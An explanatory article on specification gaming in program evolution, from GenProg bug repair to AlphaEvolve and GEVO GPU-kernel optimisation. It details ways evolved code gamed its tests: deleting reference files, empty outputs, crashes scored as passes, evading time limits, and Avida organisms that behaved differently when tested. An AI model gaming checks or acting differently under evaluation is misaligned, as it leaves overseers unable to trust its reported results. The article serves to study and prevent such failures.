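# Specification gaming in program evolution: how evolved code passes its tests by unintended routes

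## What is program evolution, and what do its tests measure?

Program evolution is an automated search for computer programs by variation and selection. A system makes many variants of a program, runs each one against a set of tests, keeps the high scorers and varies those again. Researchers have used it to repair bugs, speed up code for graphics processors and find mathematical constructions. Because the search selects programs by score alone, a program that scores well without doing the task survives just as well as one that earns the same score by doing it.

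This failure is generally called specification gaming, in which an optimiser of any kind satisfies the literal objective but misses its purpose. In machine learning it is usually called reward hacking, in which a model or agent scores highly by exploiting flaws in its reward or evaluation. In program evolution, an unintended pass is a single case in which a program gets a full or high score without doing what the author of the tests wanted to check. The exploit is the weakness in the scoring set-up that made the pass possible, together with the way the program used it.

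### One round of the classical loop

*A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair* (Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) describes a loop small enough to follow by hand. The loop starts with a C program that has a known bug, along with two kinds of test. Negative tests trigger the bug, and positive tests record what the program already does correctly. *GenProg*, a later account of the same method by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, illustrates why the positive tests are needed with a web server that crashes on a malicious request. A variant that ignores all requests no longer crashes, and it would count as a repair if no test fetched an ordinary page.

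The first population consists of 40 copies of the buggy program, each with random mutations. A mutation deletes a whole statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps it with another. The inserted code comes from elsewhere in the same program, so no new statements have to be written. The search also focuses on statements that run only when the bug appears. In one program of 21,553 lines, this reduced the statements of interest from several thousand to 34.

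The system then scores each variant by compiling it and running it on every test. The fitness function turns the test results into a score for selection, which is a weighted sum of the tests passed. A variant gets zero if it fails to compile or runs past a time limit, which is five seconds for most of the programs.

Selection then deletes the 20 lower-ranked variants. The other 20 reproduce by crossover, which joins part of one program to part of another. The usual method picks a cut point and swaps everything after it between two parents. Forrest and colleagues instead cross each survivor with the original program, which restores some of the code that mutation may have damaged. The 20 parents and their 20 children bring the population back to 40, all of them mutate, and the next round begins. The search ends when a variant passes every test, or after 20 rounds.

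Their worked example is the date routine that froze Microsoft's Zune music players on the last day of 2008. The tests ran the routine on seven day counts, two that sent it into an endless loop and five that it handled correctly. One variant passed two of the seven tests after its first mutations, survived unchanged for several rounds, and passed all seven after further mutations in the sixth round. The search then stopped, having checked only whether the seven answers matched the expected ones, not why the variant passed. Researchers in bug repair call a fix that passes every available test a "plausible patch", whether or not it is correct.

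### The same loop with a language model in it

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps the population, scoring and selection but uses large language models for mutation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its two components as a generator (the language model) and an evaluator (the fitness function, which the user normally supplies).

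In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user first writes a complete but rudimentary program and a function called `evaluate`. Comment markers surround the parts of the program that the system may change. `evaluate` runs the program and returns one or more numbers, with higher being better. If the problem is to find the largest graph with some property, `evaluate` runs the evolved code to get a graph, checks that it has the property and returns its size.

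Each pass through the loop then goes as follows.

1. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with some other past programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, the description of the problem and instructions for proposing a change.
3. The model answers with an edit: passages to find in the parent, each with its replacement. Applying the edit produces a child program.
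4. The evaluator runs the child, usually in stages. Small, cheap tests come first, and only a child that does well on them goes on to the harder ones. This saves a good deal when a full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing.
5. The child goes into the database with its scores, available as a parent from then on.

The database, or archive, ranks programs and also keeps them varied. If every parent came from the top of a single list, the population would soon consist of near-copies of one early success. AlphaEvolve uses two older ideas to prevent this. The first, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into a grid by features such as code length and keeps the best program in each cell, so a short program does not have to beat a long one to survive. The second divides the population into "islands", groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best members. OpenEvolve, an open-source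 imitation of AlphaEvolve, gives a sample configuration of 500 programs on five islands, with three top scorers and two deliberately different programs in each prompt.

In much of the mathematical work, the evolved program is itself a search procedure. Georgiev and colleagues give each candidate program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best construction it can, and score the program by that construction. A single slow call to a language model can therefore produce a program that quickly searches through millions of objects.

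In classical program evolution, the score affects which programs survive but not which statement changes next. When a language model proposes the change, its prompt includes the parent's source code and scores, and OpenEvolve can add error messages and compiler warnings from earlier runs. Even so, most proposals do not lead to the best program found. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) reports on 121 runs of four language-model systems, each 100 iterations long. The line of descent from the starting program to the final best had a median length of six on mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest problems.

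InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve is now a commercial service open to any Google Cloud customer, and that the evaluator runs on the customer's own machines. Google's side of the system proposes programs and receives their scores, so whether a score is meaningful depends on code the customer wrote.

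### The parts of a test harness

That code belongs to the test harness, which is everything that runs a candidate program and scores it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) uses "harness" more broadly, for the whole apparatus around a language model, including prompts. A test harness has several parts, and each measures something narrower than whether the program works.

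A test runs the program on one or a few inputs and gives no direct information about how it handles the rest. When the inputs stay the same from round to round, a program can store an answer for each one and produce the same test results as a program that calculates the answers.

A test oracle decides whether a program's output counts as correct. Forrest and colleagues define a test case as an input together with an oracle, and a program passes when the oracle accepts its output. Oracles are hard enough to build that they have their own literature. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys ways to distinguish the desired behaviour for an input from potentially incorrect behaviour. Some oracles demand an exact match, and others allow a margin of error. A very weak kind needs no known answer. *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023)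 generates extra inputs whose correct outputs nobody has written down, and counts a test as passed if the program does not crash. This check is easy to apply and catches some bad patches, but it accepts any wrong answer produced without a crash. Even a strict oracle judges only the output, not the steps that produced it.

Most strict oracles compare the candidate's output with a reference output, which the harness has either stored or just computed with a trusted program. A candidate that copies the reference will pass, so a match does not show that the candidate computed the answer itself. The comparison also cannot reveal an error in the reference.

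When the goal is speed, the score comes from timing the program. This is normal for GPU kernels, small programs that a graphics processor runs in many parallel threads. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends timing a candidate only after it has passed a correctness check, on representative hardware, with warm-up runs and the best of several timings to reduce noise. A timer doesn't measure how much of the required work the program did, so a program that skips the work will look fast.

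Resource limits stop candidates that run too long or use too much memory. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends a time limit of 30 minutes or less and a severe penalty score, such as −100,000, for any program that exceeds it. These limits catch endless loops but not programs that immediately return an empty answer.

The last part is the boundary that determines which files and memory the candidate can reach while it runs. In Google's tutorial for AlphaEvolve, users score candidates on their own machine with Python's `exec()`, which runs code inside the calling process. How much of that process the candidate can access depends on the restrictions the harness author adds. Memory raises a similar problem in lower-level languages. An out-of-bounds read happens when a program reads a memory address outside the data it was given, such as the eleventh element of a ten-element list.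 In C and the languages common for GPU kernels, such a read often causes no error. The program receives whatever value is at that address, and an oracle that compares outputs does not record where the value came from.

### Which programs pass

Suppose the task is to write an absolute-value function, which removes the minus sign from a negative number and leaves other numbers alone. The tests are 3, −4 and 0, with reference outputs 3, 4 and 0. This program passes all three:

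```python
def absolute(x):
    if x == -4:
        return 4
    return x
```

The patch above is wrong on every negative number except −4. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018) divides the inputs in such cases into those on which the original program misbehaves and those on which it is already right. If the original program returned `x` unchanged, it misbehaves on all negative numbers, and the patch repairs only the one in the tests.

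The general statement takes only a few sets. Let *S* be all the programs that the search could produce, *T* the tests, *P*(*T*) the programs in *S* that pass every test in *T*, and *C* the correct programs in *S*. The unintended passes are the programs in *P*(*T*) that are not in *C*:

*U*(*T*) = *P*(*T*) \ *C*

*Program Repair* (2022) divides the candidate fixes for a bug in the same way, calls the test suite an incomplete specification, and notes that the passing patches are rarely all correct. If the reference outputs are right, the correct programs are all in *P*(*T*). If one output is wrong, say because someone typed 5 as the answer for −4, the correct programs fail and every pass is unintended.

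Many functions besides the absolute value pass all three tests. If inputs and outputs are whole numbers from −10 to 10, the tests fix the output for three of the 21 inputs and leave 18 free, each with 21 possible outputs. So 21<sup>18</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>, different functions pass, and only one of them is the absolute value. This number overstates the danger, because a search does not pick functions at random and most of these functions have no short program, although the special case for −4 is very short.

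Evolution can also easily reach the program that treats −4 as a special case. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises giving partial credit, so that a program passing four tests out of five scores 0.8, because the search needs a signal of progress. Under such a rule, a program that returns `x` unchanged already scores two thirds. One edit, returning `-x` whenever `x` is below zero, makes the program correct and gives it full marks. Adding the special case for −4 also gives it full marks. The two edited programs have the same fitness, so selection on these tests does not favor the correct one.

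More tests help because adding one can remove programs from *P*(*T*) but can never let a new one in. A fourth test on −7 removes the program above, though a program with special cases for both −4 and −7 would still pass. Careful evaluators therefore keep some tests out of the search and use them only to check its result. Stored answers for −4 and −7 are useless on a held-out test such as −9. Pelleriti and colleagues made this check on the contest problems by rescoring the runs' successive best programs on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems on which they were scored, meaning that they improved on the public tests without a matching gain on the private ones.

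Held-out inputs alone do not expose a program that influences the verdict by means other than its output. Forrest and colleagues define a pass as the oracle accepting the program's output, which assumes that the program has no other influence on the verdict. But a program that can write to the file of reference outputs or interfere with the clock does have other influence. *P*(*T*) can still be defined as the set of programs that pass when the harness actually runs, but membership then depends on file permissions and memory layout as well as on the function a program computes. If a program can replace the reference outputs with its own answers, it passes on 3, −4 and 0, and also on −9 in the same harness.

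## How did early evolved programs pass without doing the task?

Researchers had been seeing unintended passes for more than twenty years before anyone collected them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2020) brought together stories that had mostly circulated by word of mouth. The organisers sent a call to mailing lists in digital evolution, a field that runs evolution inside computers to solve engineering problems or to study evolution itself. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author.

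Lehman and colleagues sort the 32 anecdotes into four categories. In "misspecified fitness functions", the score did not measure what the researcher wanted, and in "unintended debugging", the search exploited a bug that nobody knew about. The other two categories cover legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations and results that resemble biology, so not all of the anecdotes are unintended passes. Many involve robots and simulated creatures, such as tall bodies that scored well for speed by falling over. In the cases most relevant to program evolution, some part of the test harness failed.

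### Tests that were too weak

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg, the bug-repair system, on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

Lehman and colleagues do not print the check, but a programmer might well write it like this:

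```python
def in_order(output):
    for i in range(len(output) - 1):
        if output[i] > output[i + 1]:
            return False
    return True
```

The function returns `True` unless two neighbouring numbers are in the wrong order. An empty list has no pairs, so it passes. The list 1, 2, 3 passes too, whatever numbers the program was supposed to sort. A correct sorting program must also keep every number from the input, but the tests checked only the order. Comparing how often each number occurs in the input and output would have caught the empty list.

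In the conference keynote *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, describes a similar case from the system's first days. The program was nullhttpd, a small web server, with five tests for things like fetching pages. It had a bug in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a server, and GenProg responded by removing the POST feature.

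Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer explain the bug in *Current Challenges in Automatic Software Repair*. The server did not check the content length stated in a POST request, so an attacker could give a negative length and overwrite memory. A proper repair rejects lengths of zero or less, and GenProg could copy that check from elsewhere in the server's code. Removing POST support also stops the attack, and only a test with an ordinary POST request can distinguish the two repairs. Weimer reports that GenProg produced a high-quality repair when the researchers added a sixth test.

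### Missing files, misread crashes and idle programs

In another project, the test harness kept the correct outputs in text files and scored programs by how closely their output matched. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them by hand and found that they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted the files of correct outputs when it ran, and the test function then gave full marks to it and all its peers.

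The collection does not include the test function, but an ordinary shell command would behave in this way:

```sh
diff your-output.txt trusted-output.txt | grep -c '^[<>]'
```

The first half of the command lists the lines on which the two files differ and the second half counts them, so a count of zero means a perfect match. If the trusted file is missing, `diff` reports an error on a separate channel and lists no differing lines, so the count is zero for every program until someone restores the file.

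The file deletion changed the test harness itself, so programs with no code for deleting files passed too. Reading the source of those programs would not have shown why they had perfect scores. The deletion also kept selection from favoring correct programs, since broken ones now had the same fitness.

Weimer's keynote describes another case, in which the test harness counted a crash as a success. When a Unix program ends, the process that started it receives a single number that encodes both the program's exit code, where zero means success, and the signal that killed the program, if any. The test harness for the programming language PHP and GenProg's wrapper around it decoded this number differently. GenProg's "repair" was a program that always crashed with a segmentation fault, the error for an illegal memory access.

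Suppose that one side kept only the exit code by shifting the number eight bits to the right. A program that ends with exit code 1 produces the number 256, which the shift turns into 1, a failure. A segmentation fault (signal 11) produces the number 11, which the shift turns into 0, so the harness would record a pass.

Resource limits can also fail. To stop endless loops, the researchers limited the processor time a program could use, but GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program waits without computing, so it uses almost no processor time however long it runs. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped these programs.

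The sleeping programs are the weakest GenProg example of an unintended pass. Neither Lehman and colleagues nor Weimer gives their scores, and a program that never finishes would normally fail any test that needs its answer. The programs certainly evaded a limit, though. Weimer lists them as a problem of sandboxing, the isolation of a program from the machine it runs on. The same list includes programs that killed the shell that had launched them, used up memory until Linux killed GenProg itself, or emailed developers so often that Amazon's cloud service suspected spam.

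### An overflow and a crashed opponent

In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software controllers to stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the controller slows the aircraft by applying pressure to two drums attached to the cable. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without too much stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot. Feldt expected good controllers to take many generations to evolve, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

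Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator that supplied the scores. When a controller produced an enormous force, the number became too large to store and rolled over, so the simulator sometimes calculated a force of zero. Zero force meant no stress on anything, which earned a perfect score. Even a fitness function that defined a gentle landing correctly could have rewarded these controllers, because it received a false measurement.

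Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but in the standard floating-point format a result that is too large becomes infinity. Whole numbers stored in a fixed space typically roll over instead. For example, a 16-bit counter at 65,535 returns to 0 when a program adds 1. The fault may therefore have been in a whole-number step of the calculation. The paper they cite, Feldt (1998), is about whether separately evolved controllers fail on different inputs, so that a system could combine several for reliability. It compares 80 controllers on 10,000 test cases, and its abstract does not mention the overflow. But Feldt is a co-author of the collection, so the account comes from the person who ran the experiment.

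In a competition, the opponents are part of the harness, because a candidate's score depends on what they do. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output units used an exponential function, which gave it an enormous range of possible moves. For example, such a unit turns an internal value of 20 into about 485 million.

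The evolved network won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the new move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. A program that stores every square in a rectangle needs about a trillion squares to include a move a million squares away both horizontally and vertically. The harness recorded the winners correctly, but a win was now weak evidence of skill at the game. The collection cites earlier papers on the network's method but none on the tournament, so this story rests on the recollection of those involved.

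### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

In an experiment at Michigan State University, Charles Ofria began by trying to prevent evolving programs from improving. His laboratory worked with Avida, a system in which short programs, called digital organisms, copy themselves and mutate. This kind of evolution has no explicit fitness function, but organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. When an organism performs computational tasks on numbers it receives, Avida runs its code faster, so it also copies itself faster.

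Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. One way is robustness, having code that still works after most mutations. Gains from performing tasks would have obscured the effect of robustness, so he tried to block every mutation that made an organism replicate faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

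Replication rates should then have stopped improving, and at first they did, but later they began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment gave the organisms the same inputs every time. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. A mutant that did not copy itself during the test did not measure as faster than its parent, so the system did not remove it, and it replicated at its improved rate once back in the population. Lehman and colleagues liken this to playing dead in front of a predator.

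The word "recognise", as used for this behaviour, should be taken to mean only that the organism had code that made its replication depend on the input. It does not imply that the organism reasoned about being under evaluation, as a language model might. The screening selected for such code because it removed fast mutants without it and spared those that had it.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the normal one. This helped, because organisms could no longer pass by stopping on a few fixed numbers, but replication rates still crept up. The organisms now used randomness to perform the rewarding tasks only some of the time. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, an organism that performs a task half of the time has a 50% chance of not performing it during the test, so half of these organisms survive and can then replicate faster in the population.

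A little arithmetic shows why this is hard to catch by testing. If an organism performs the task with probability *p*, a single test misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If Ofria had repeated the test *n* times, and each test had given one independent chance to observe the task, the probability of missing it every time would have been

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With ten tests, an organism that performs the task half of the time passes all ten in about one of a thousand attempts, while one that performs it a tenth of the time passes in about 35% of attempts. The second organism gains less speed from the task, but it still gains some, and its unmutated copies don't have to pass the tests again.

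Ofria finally fixed the problem by removing the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism could then keep its measured rate low only by actually replicating slowly, so it no longer gained an advantage.

Carl Zimmer reported this story from the laboratory in Discover 13 years before the collection appeared. A summary of his article, *Testing Darwin* (2005), includes both Ofria's scheme for killing improved mutants and the organisms that played dead. In the summary, the organisms stop processing numbers during the test, while in the later account they stop replicating. Either behaviour would hide an improvement, and the two versions agree on all the other details they share.

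### Where the GenProg stories come from

The GenProg stories about the empty list and the sleeping programs are less well documented than their fame suggests. Lehman and colleagues cite the printed version of Weimer's 2013 keynote for both, but the text Weimer published in the conference proceedings is an abstract with a list of references. It contains neither story, though Weimer does promise a frank discussion of mistakes if time allows.

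The stories are on the slides of the talk. The sorting story includes the test, the repair and a remark that more tests yield a better repair, but no code, date or number of runs. The slides cover the sleeping programs in a single line. Weimer is a well-placed source because he helped create GenProg and co-authored the collection, but the sorting evaluation took place at another institution.

The collection's source for the deleted files is *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010), but that paper does not report a deletion. One could plausibly have happened during the project, which applied GenProg's kinds of mutation, without safety checks, to assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out. Schulte and colleagues warn that a variant could run arbitrary code. They scored variants inside a virtual machine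 to protect the host computer, and left out two programs because the test set-up did not isolate misbehaving variants well enough.

Weimer's slides place the deletion in GenProg's work on binary and assembly code, which fits the account by Lehman and colleagues, but the details match less well. On the slide, the repair deletes the trusted output and prints nothing, with no mention of other programs that benefited. Lehman and colleagues describe a score based on the difference from the target output, whereas the fitness function in the 2010 paper was a weighted count of the tests passed. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer all coauthored the collection, so a deletion of this kind very probably happened, though it is less certain how the harness turned it into a perfect score.

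### Unintended debugging

Lehman and colleagues argue that these failures are useful as well as frustrating, because they expose bugs in the simulator or hardware that the researcher usually doesn't know about and that would otherwise have remained. They report that in the GenProg cases, a better fitness function or a ban on certain behaviours eventually led to properly repaired programs.

Feldt built on this in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), which proposed evolving programs at the start of a project, when developers still know little about the problem. The results can show them which inputs are difficult and which requirements they should reconsider. In a 2002 thesis, Feldt concluded that the programs evolved for an embedded control system had little potential in real fault-tolerant software but were helpful for exploring design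 decisions and weighing requirements against each other. Lehman and colleagues credit this work with helping to start search-based software engineering, which applies such searches to software development.

Weimer suggests asking, before giving a test to a repair system, whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. An empty program would pass two of his example tests, one that only requires a program to finish within ten seconds and one that only requires its output to lack a particular bad string. Such tests can stay in a test suite for years without causing trouble, because a human programmer is unlikely to submit an empty program as a repair. Weimer's formula for the quality of a repair is the lower of the quality of the repair technique and the quality of the test suite.

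The argument for debugging holds only if somebody notices the exploit. In the cases above, the results looked wrong. Feldt's controllers were too good too early, the perfect scores after the file deletion appeared all at once, and Ofria's replication rates rose in an experiment designed to hold them down. An exploit that raised scores gradually to a believable level would have given the researchers much less reason to look for a bug.

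### What selected anecdotes can show

A single reliable case shows that a failure can happen, and a good description also shows how. Anyone can confirm that a check for sorted order passes an empty list, but we rely on testimony for the claim that a search actually produced a program that exploited this. The testimony is mostly first-hand, and Lehman and colleagues describe their collection as fact-checked. However, some of the events were about twenty years old by then, and the discrepancies in the file-deletion story show that details can change.

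The collection cannot show how often program evolution produces unintended passes. The ratio of 32 out of 90 measures only how selective the editors were. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many searches researchers ran and how many ended in an unintended pass, and nobody counted either. The editors asked for surprising stories and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection, which makes unintended passes look more common than they are. The collection also omits every exploit that researchers forgot, kept to themselves or never detected, which makes them look less common. The size of each bias is unknown.

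Lehman and colleagues write that digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often by selecting for something other than what they intended, and they conclude that surprises are common. Their anecdotes give this some support, since they come from the work of more than 50 researchers on very different systems. The problem is therefore not limited to one laboratory or piece of software, but it could still be rare in each setting. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners, but acknowledge that a survey would also rely on researchers' self-reports.

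Published papers do not easily fill the gap because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, researchers conventionally report their final, successful experiments as if they had run no others. The 2010 paper on assembly code may be an example. In *Current Challenges in Automatic Software Repair*, GenProg's creators gave their informal impression that, when the tests were inadequate, GenProg seemed more likely to remove functionality than to introduce a new security hole. Their retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), notes that the quality of repairs became a major subject of later research. Researchers had to audit GenProg's published patches one by one to find out how often they had passed their tests without being correct.

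## How can code that reads outside its memory pass every test?

A program that reads outside its own data often gets a harmless value back and still produces an acceptable output. The best-documented example in evolved code is a version of SIMCoV, which simulates how the COVID-19 virus spreads in a lung. It passed its tests and ran faster than the original, but it crashed when researchers used it to simulate a larger area of lung.

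Liou, Awan and colleagues (2022) evolved SIMCoV's code with GEVO, a tool for speeding up GPU kernels, in *Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization*. Liou, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced the tool in *GEVO*.

### Selecting for speed

GenProg's usual version edits source code, while GEVO edits LLVM-IR, an intermediate code that the compiler produces between source code and machine instructions. A mutation copies, deletes, moves, replaces or swaps instructions, or changes one of an instruction's inputs. If an edit leaves an instruction without an input, GEVO supplies another value of the right type. Most random edits still break the kernel, but Liou, Wang and colleagues report that 5% to 30% of single mutations typically pass the available tests.

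At this level, an `if` that guards a memory access is a comparison followed by a conditional jump. Changing either one can disable the guard.

SIMCoV represents a slice of lung as a grid of points and gives each point its own GPU thread. At every step, immune cells called T cells enter the tissue and move around, lung cells become infected or die, and virus and inflammatory signals spread to neighbouring points. The GPU version had 1,197 lines of code in eight kernels, which compiled to 1,712 LLVM-IR instructions.

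GEVO eliminated any variant that failed a test and scored the rest only on their kernels' running time, averaged over the tests. It kept a population of 256 variants, carried the best four unchanged into each new round, and ran for two days, or about 130 rounds.

SIMCoV came with no formal test data, so Liou and colleagues used the unmodified program's output as the reference. They fixed the random seed, but the output could still vary between runs. When two T cells try to move to the same point, the winner depends on the order in which the GPU runs their threads. An exact comparison could therefore have rejected the original program, so they allowed some deviation, which they measured with a mean and a variance for each value. They don't give the formula or the threshold.

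During the search, each variant simulated a 100×100 grid for 2,500 steps, usually too few for the infection to reach a steady state. The researchers held back two larger tests for the final program, one with 10,000 steps on the same grid and one with a 2,500×2,500 grid.

### The missing boundary check

A point in the middle of the grid has neighbours on every side, but a point on the edge does not. Before SIMCoV adds up the signals around a point, it checks that each neighbour exists. In simplified form, with four neighbours, the code for a 100×100 grid might look like this:

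```c
float total = 0;
if (row > 0)  total += signal[i - 100];  // above
if (row < 99) total += signal[i + 100];  // below
if (col > 0)  total += signal[i - 1];    // left
if (col < 99) total += signal[i + 1];    // right
```

GEVO's edits disabled these checks, so every thread read all its neighbours whether or not they existed. This change alone made the program about 20% faster. Liou and colleagues found that 31% of the kernel's instructions had been for boundary comparisons. The thread for every point has to run these comparisons, although only 396 of the 10,000 points on a 100×100 grid lie on the edge.

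The evolved program passed on the small grid but stopped with a segmentation fault on the 2,500×2,500 grid. Liou and colleagues traced the fault to the missing checks. They mention no failure in the longer run on the small grid. That run gave wrong values more time to spread, but the program still accessed the same memory locations, because the offsets depend on the size of the grid and not on the number of steps.

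### Where the reads land

The simplified code stores the grid row by row in one array, so the point at row *r* and column *c* has the index 100*r* + *c*. The indices run from 0 to 9,999.

For example, the point (0,5) is in the top row and has index 5. For the point above it, the code reads index 5 − 100 = −95, which is out of bounds, 95 places before the array starts.

The point (7,99), at the right-hand edge, has index 799. The code looks for its right-hand neighbour at index 800. That index is valid in the array, but it belongs to (8,0), at the other end of the next row, so the program reads the wrong cell.

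The code looks up four neighbours for every point in the grid, and 400 of these lookups are for neighbours that do not exist. Of those 400, 202 read outside the array and the other 198 read the wrong cell inside it.

Neither kind of mistake necessarily causes an error, because the hardware doesn't track where an array begins and ends. It manages memory in fixed-size blocks called pages, which hold 4,096 bytes on many ordinary processors and often far more on GPUs. When a program reads from an address, the hardware looks up the page that contains it and raises a fault only if the address is unmapped, meaning the program has no page there. Otherwise the read goes ahead, whatever the page contains.

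This could explain why the small grid passed. If each value takes four bytes, the small array occupies 40,000 bytes and the stray reads reach at most 400 bytes beyond either end. Several small arrays can share one large GPU page, so those reads would probably land in another array or in unused space. The large array occupies 25 million bytes, and the stray reads reach 10,000 bytes beyond it. An array of this size fills many pages, and the next page may well be unmapped. This explanation is based on general knowledge of how memory works. Liou and colleagues show that one grid passed and the other crashed, but they did not trace the addresses.

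### Why the output looked right

To pass, the code also had to produce acceptable results from the values it read. A missing neighbour should add nothing to the total, so the total is still correct if an out-of-bounds read returns zero, and unused memory often contains zeros. Reading the wrong cell can also be harmless, because an infection starts at a few sites and points far from them have no signal at first. Even an exact comparison would find no difference in these cases.

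When the stray value isn't zero, a tolerance can hide it. Suppose a harness accepts any average signal within 1% of the reference, and the correct average is 1. If each of the 198 wrong cells adds 0.1 to a total, the average over the 10,000 points rises by

198 × 0.1 / 10,000 ≈ 0.002

This is a fifth of the permitted error. The numbers are invented, but they show how a comparison over the whole grid can dilute mistakes at its edge. Over many steps, the errors could spread.

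Tests of GPU programs often need to allow small numerical differences even when nothing in the programs is random, because faster kernels usually add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, point out that real bugs can cause differences of the same size. In their example, an optimisation wrongly leaves out clipping, a step that limits values to a range. The resulting code can look correct on some test inputs but make a machine-learning model less accurate.

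Tolerance clearly mattered in one of GEVO's earlier results. In a program that simulates heat on a chip, GEVO removed some of the commands that make threads wait for each other. The outputs then varied slightly from run to run, probably because threads were reading temperatures that others had not yet updated. The variation always stayed below the 1% error that Liou, Wang and colleagues had allowed.

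### Zero padding

After studying the edit, Liou and colleagues found a legitimate way to drop the boundary checks. They surrounded the grid with a border of zeros, so every real point had a neighbour on each side. This version kept a 14% speedup and needed very little extra memory.

Padding turns the 100×100 grid into a 102×102 grid. The point (*r*, *c*) now has the index 102(*r* + 1) + (*c* + 1), and the points above and below it are 102 places away.

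| Lookup | Index without padding | What is there | Index with padding | What is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above (0,5) | −95 | Memory before the array | 6 | Zero |
| Below (99,5) | 10,005 | Memory after the array | 10,308 | Zero |
| Left of (7,0) | 699 | Point (6,99) | 816 | Zero |
| Right of (7,99) | 800 | Point (8,0) | 917 | Zero |

The kernel can now read four neighbours for every point without checking anything. Each missing neighbour adds zero to the total, so the result no longer depends on what is next to the array. The padding takes 404 extra points on the small grid, about 4%, and 10,004 on the large one, about 0.16%.

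The method works only if the padding stays at zero and zero is the right value for a missing neighbour. Zero is right for a sum, but a kernel that finds the smallest neighbouring value would need a very large number in the border.

The paper reports an overall speedup of 29% for SIMCoV on the same GPU, an NVIDIA P100. This figure seems to include the unsafe edit, and Liou and colleagues give no total for the evolved program with padding. If the other improvements stayed the same and the speedups combined by multiplication, replacing the 20% speedup with the 14% one would leave a total of about 23%.

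### Other speedups that relied on the tests

A search for faster code favors removing any check that the tests don't need, and speed is the most common goal in this kind of research. Among the 386 papers reviewed in *A Comprehensive Survey of Benchmarks for Automated Improvement of Software's Non-Functional Properties* (Blot and Petke, 2022), reducing execution time was a goal in 62%, though only 18% used evolutionary methods.

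In 2020, Liou, Wang and colleagues ran GEVO on 13 programs from Rodinia, a standard collection of GPU benchmarks, and several of the speedups it produced depended on the test inputs. In three of the programs, GEVO removed whole branches that the inputs never reached. Removing them is useful if the program will only receive such inputs, and a bug otherwise.

The most extreme case was a program that searches a B+ tree, a data structure for looking up records. One of the program's input arguments already contained the indices it was supposed to output. GEVO removed almost the entire kernel, which made the program more than five times as fast. Every remaining read could be legal, so a memory checker would have nothing to report. The held-out tests came from the same input generator as the original tests, so they could easily have supplied the answer again.

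Liou, Wang and colleagues class this as memoization, the reuse of a stored result. It looks more like an unintended pass, because someone who needs to search a tree does not normally have the answer already. It also greatly raises their headline result, an average speedup of 49% with exact outputs. If that is a simple average over the 13 programs, the other 12 averaged only about 19%.

Missing initialisation is harder to judge. In an early version of ADEPT, a program that aligns DNA sequences, GEVO removed the code that cleared an area of memory before use, and the kernel became more than 30 times faster. A kernel that reads uncleared memory gets whatever an earlier computation left there, and some generated kernels have picked up the correct answer this way. But ADEPT had much stronger tests than SIMCoV. Liou and colleagues required exact results on 30,000 pairs of sequences during the search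 and on 4.6 million held-out pairs afterwards. A human expert had also removed this code from a later version. Liou and colleagues' explanation is unclear, since they suggest that the kernel can do without the initialisation and then call it necessary but badly implemented.

Older work on evolving GPU code put more restrictions on the programs. In *Evolving a CUDA kernel from an nVidia template*, Langdon and Harman (2010) evolved a kernel for part of the compression program gzip. They built candidates from a grammar, a set of rules for what the code may look like, and compared each candidate's output with that of the original program. According to Langdon's slides on the project, the grammar ensured that the evolved code was legal, would compile and run, and would eventually stop.

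These guarantees do not by themselves keep array indices in range. `signal[i - 100]` is legal code, but whether it reads inside the array depends on the value of `i` at run time. A grammar could allow only index expressions that are always safe, but it would also exclude some useful programs.

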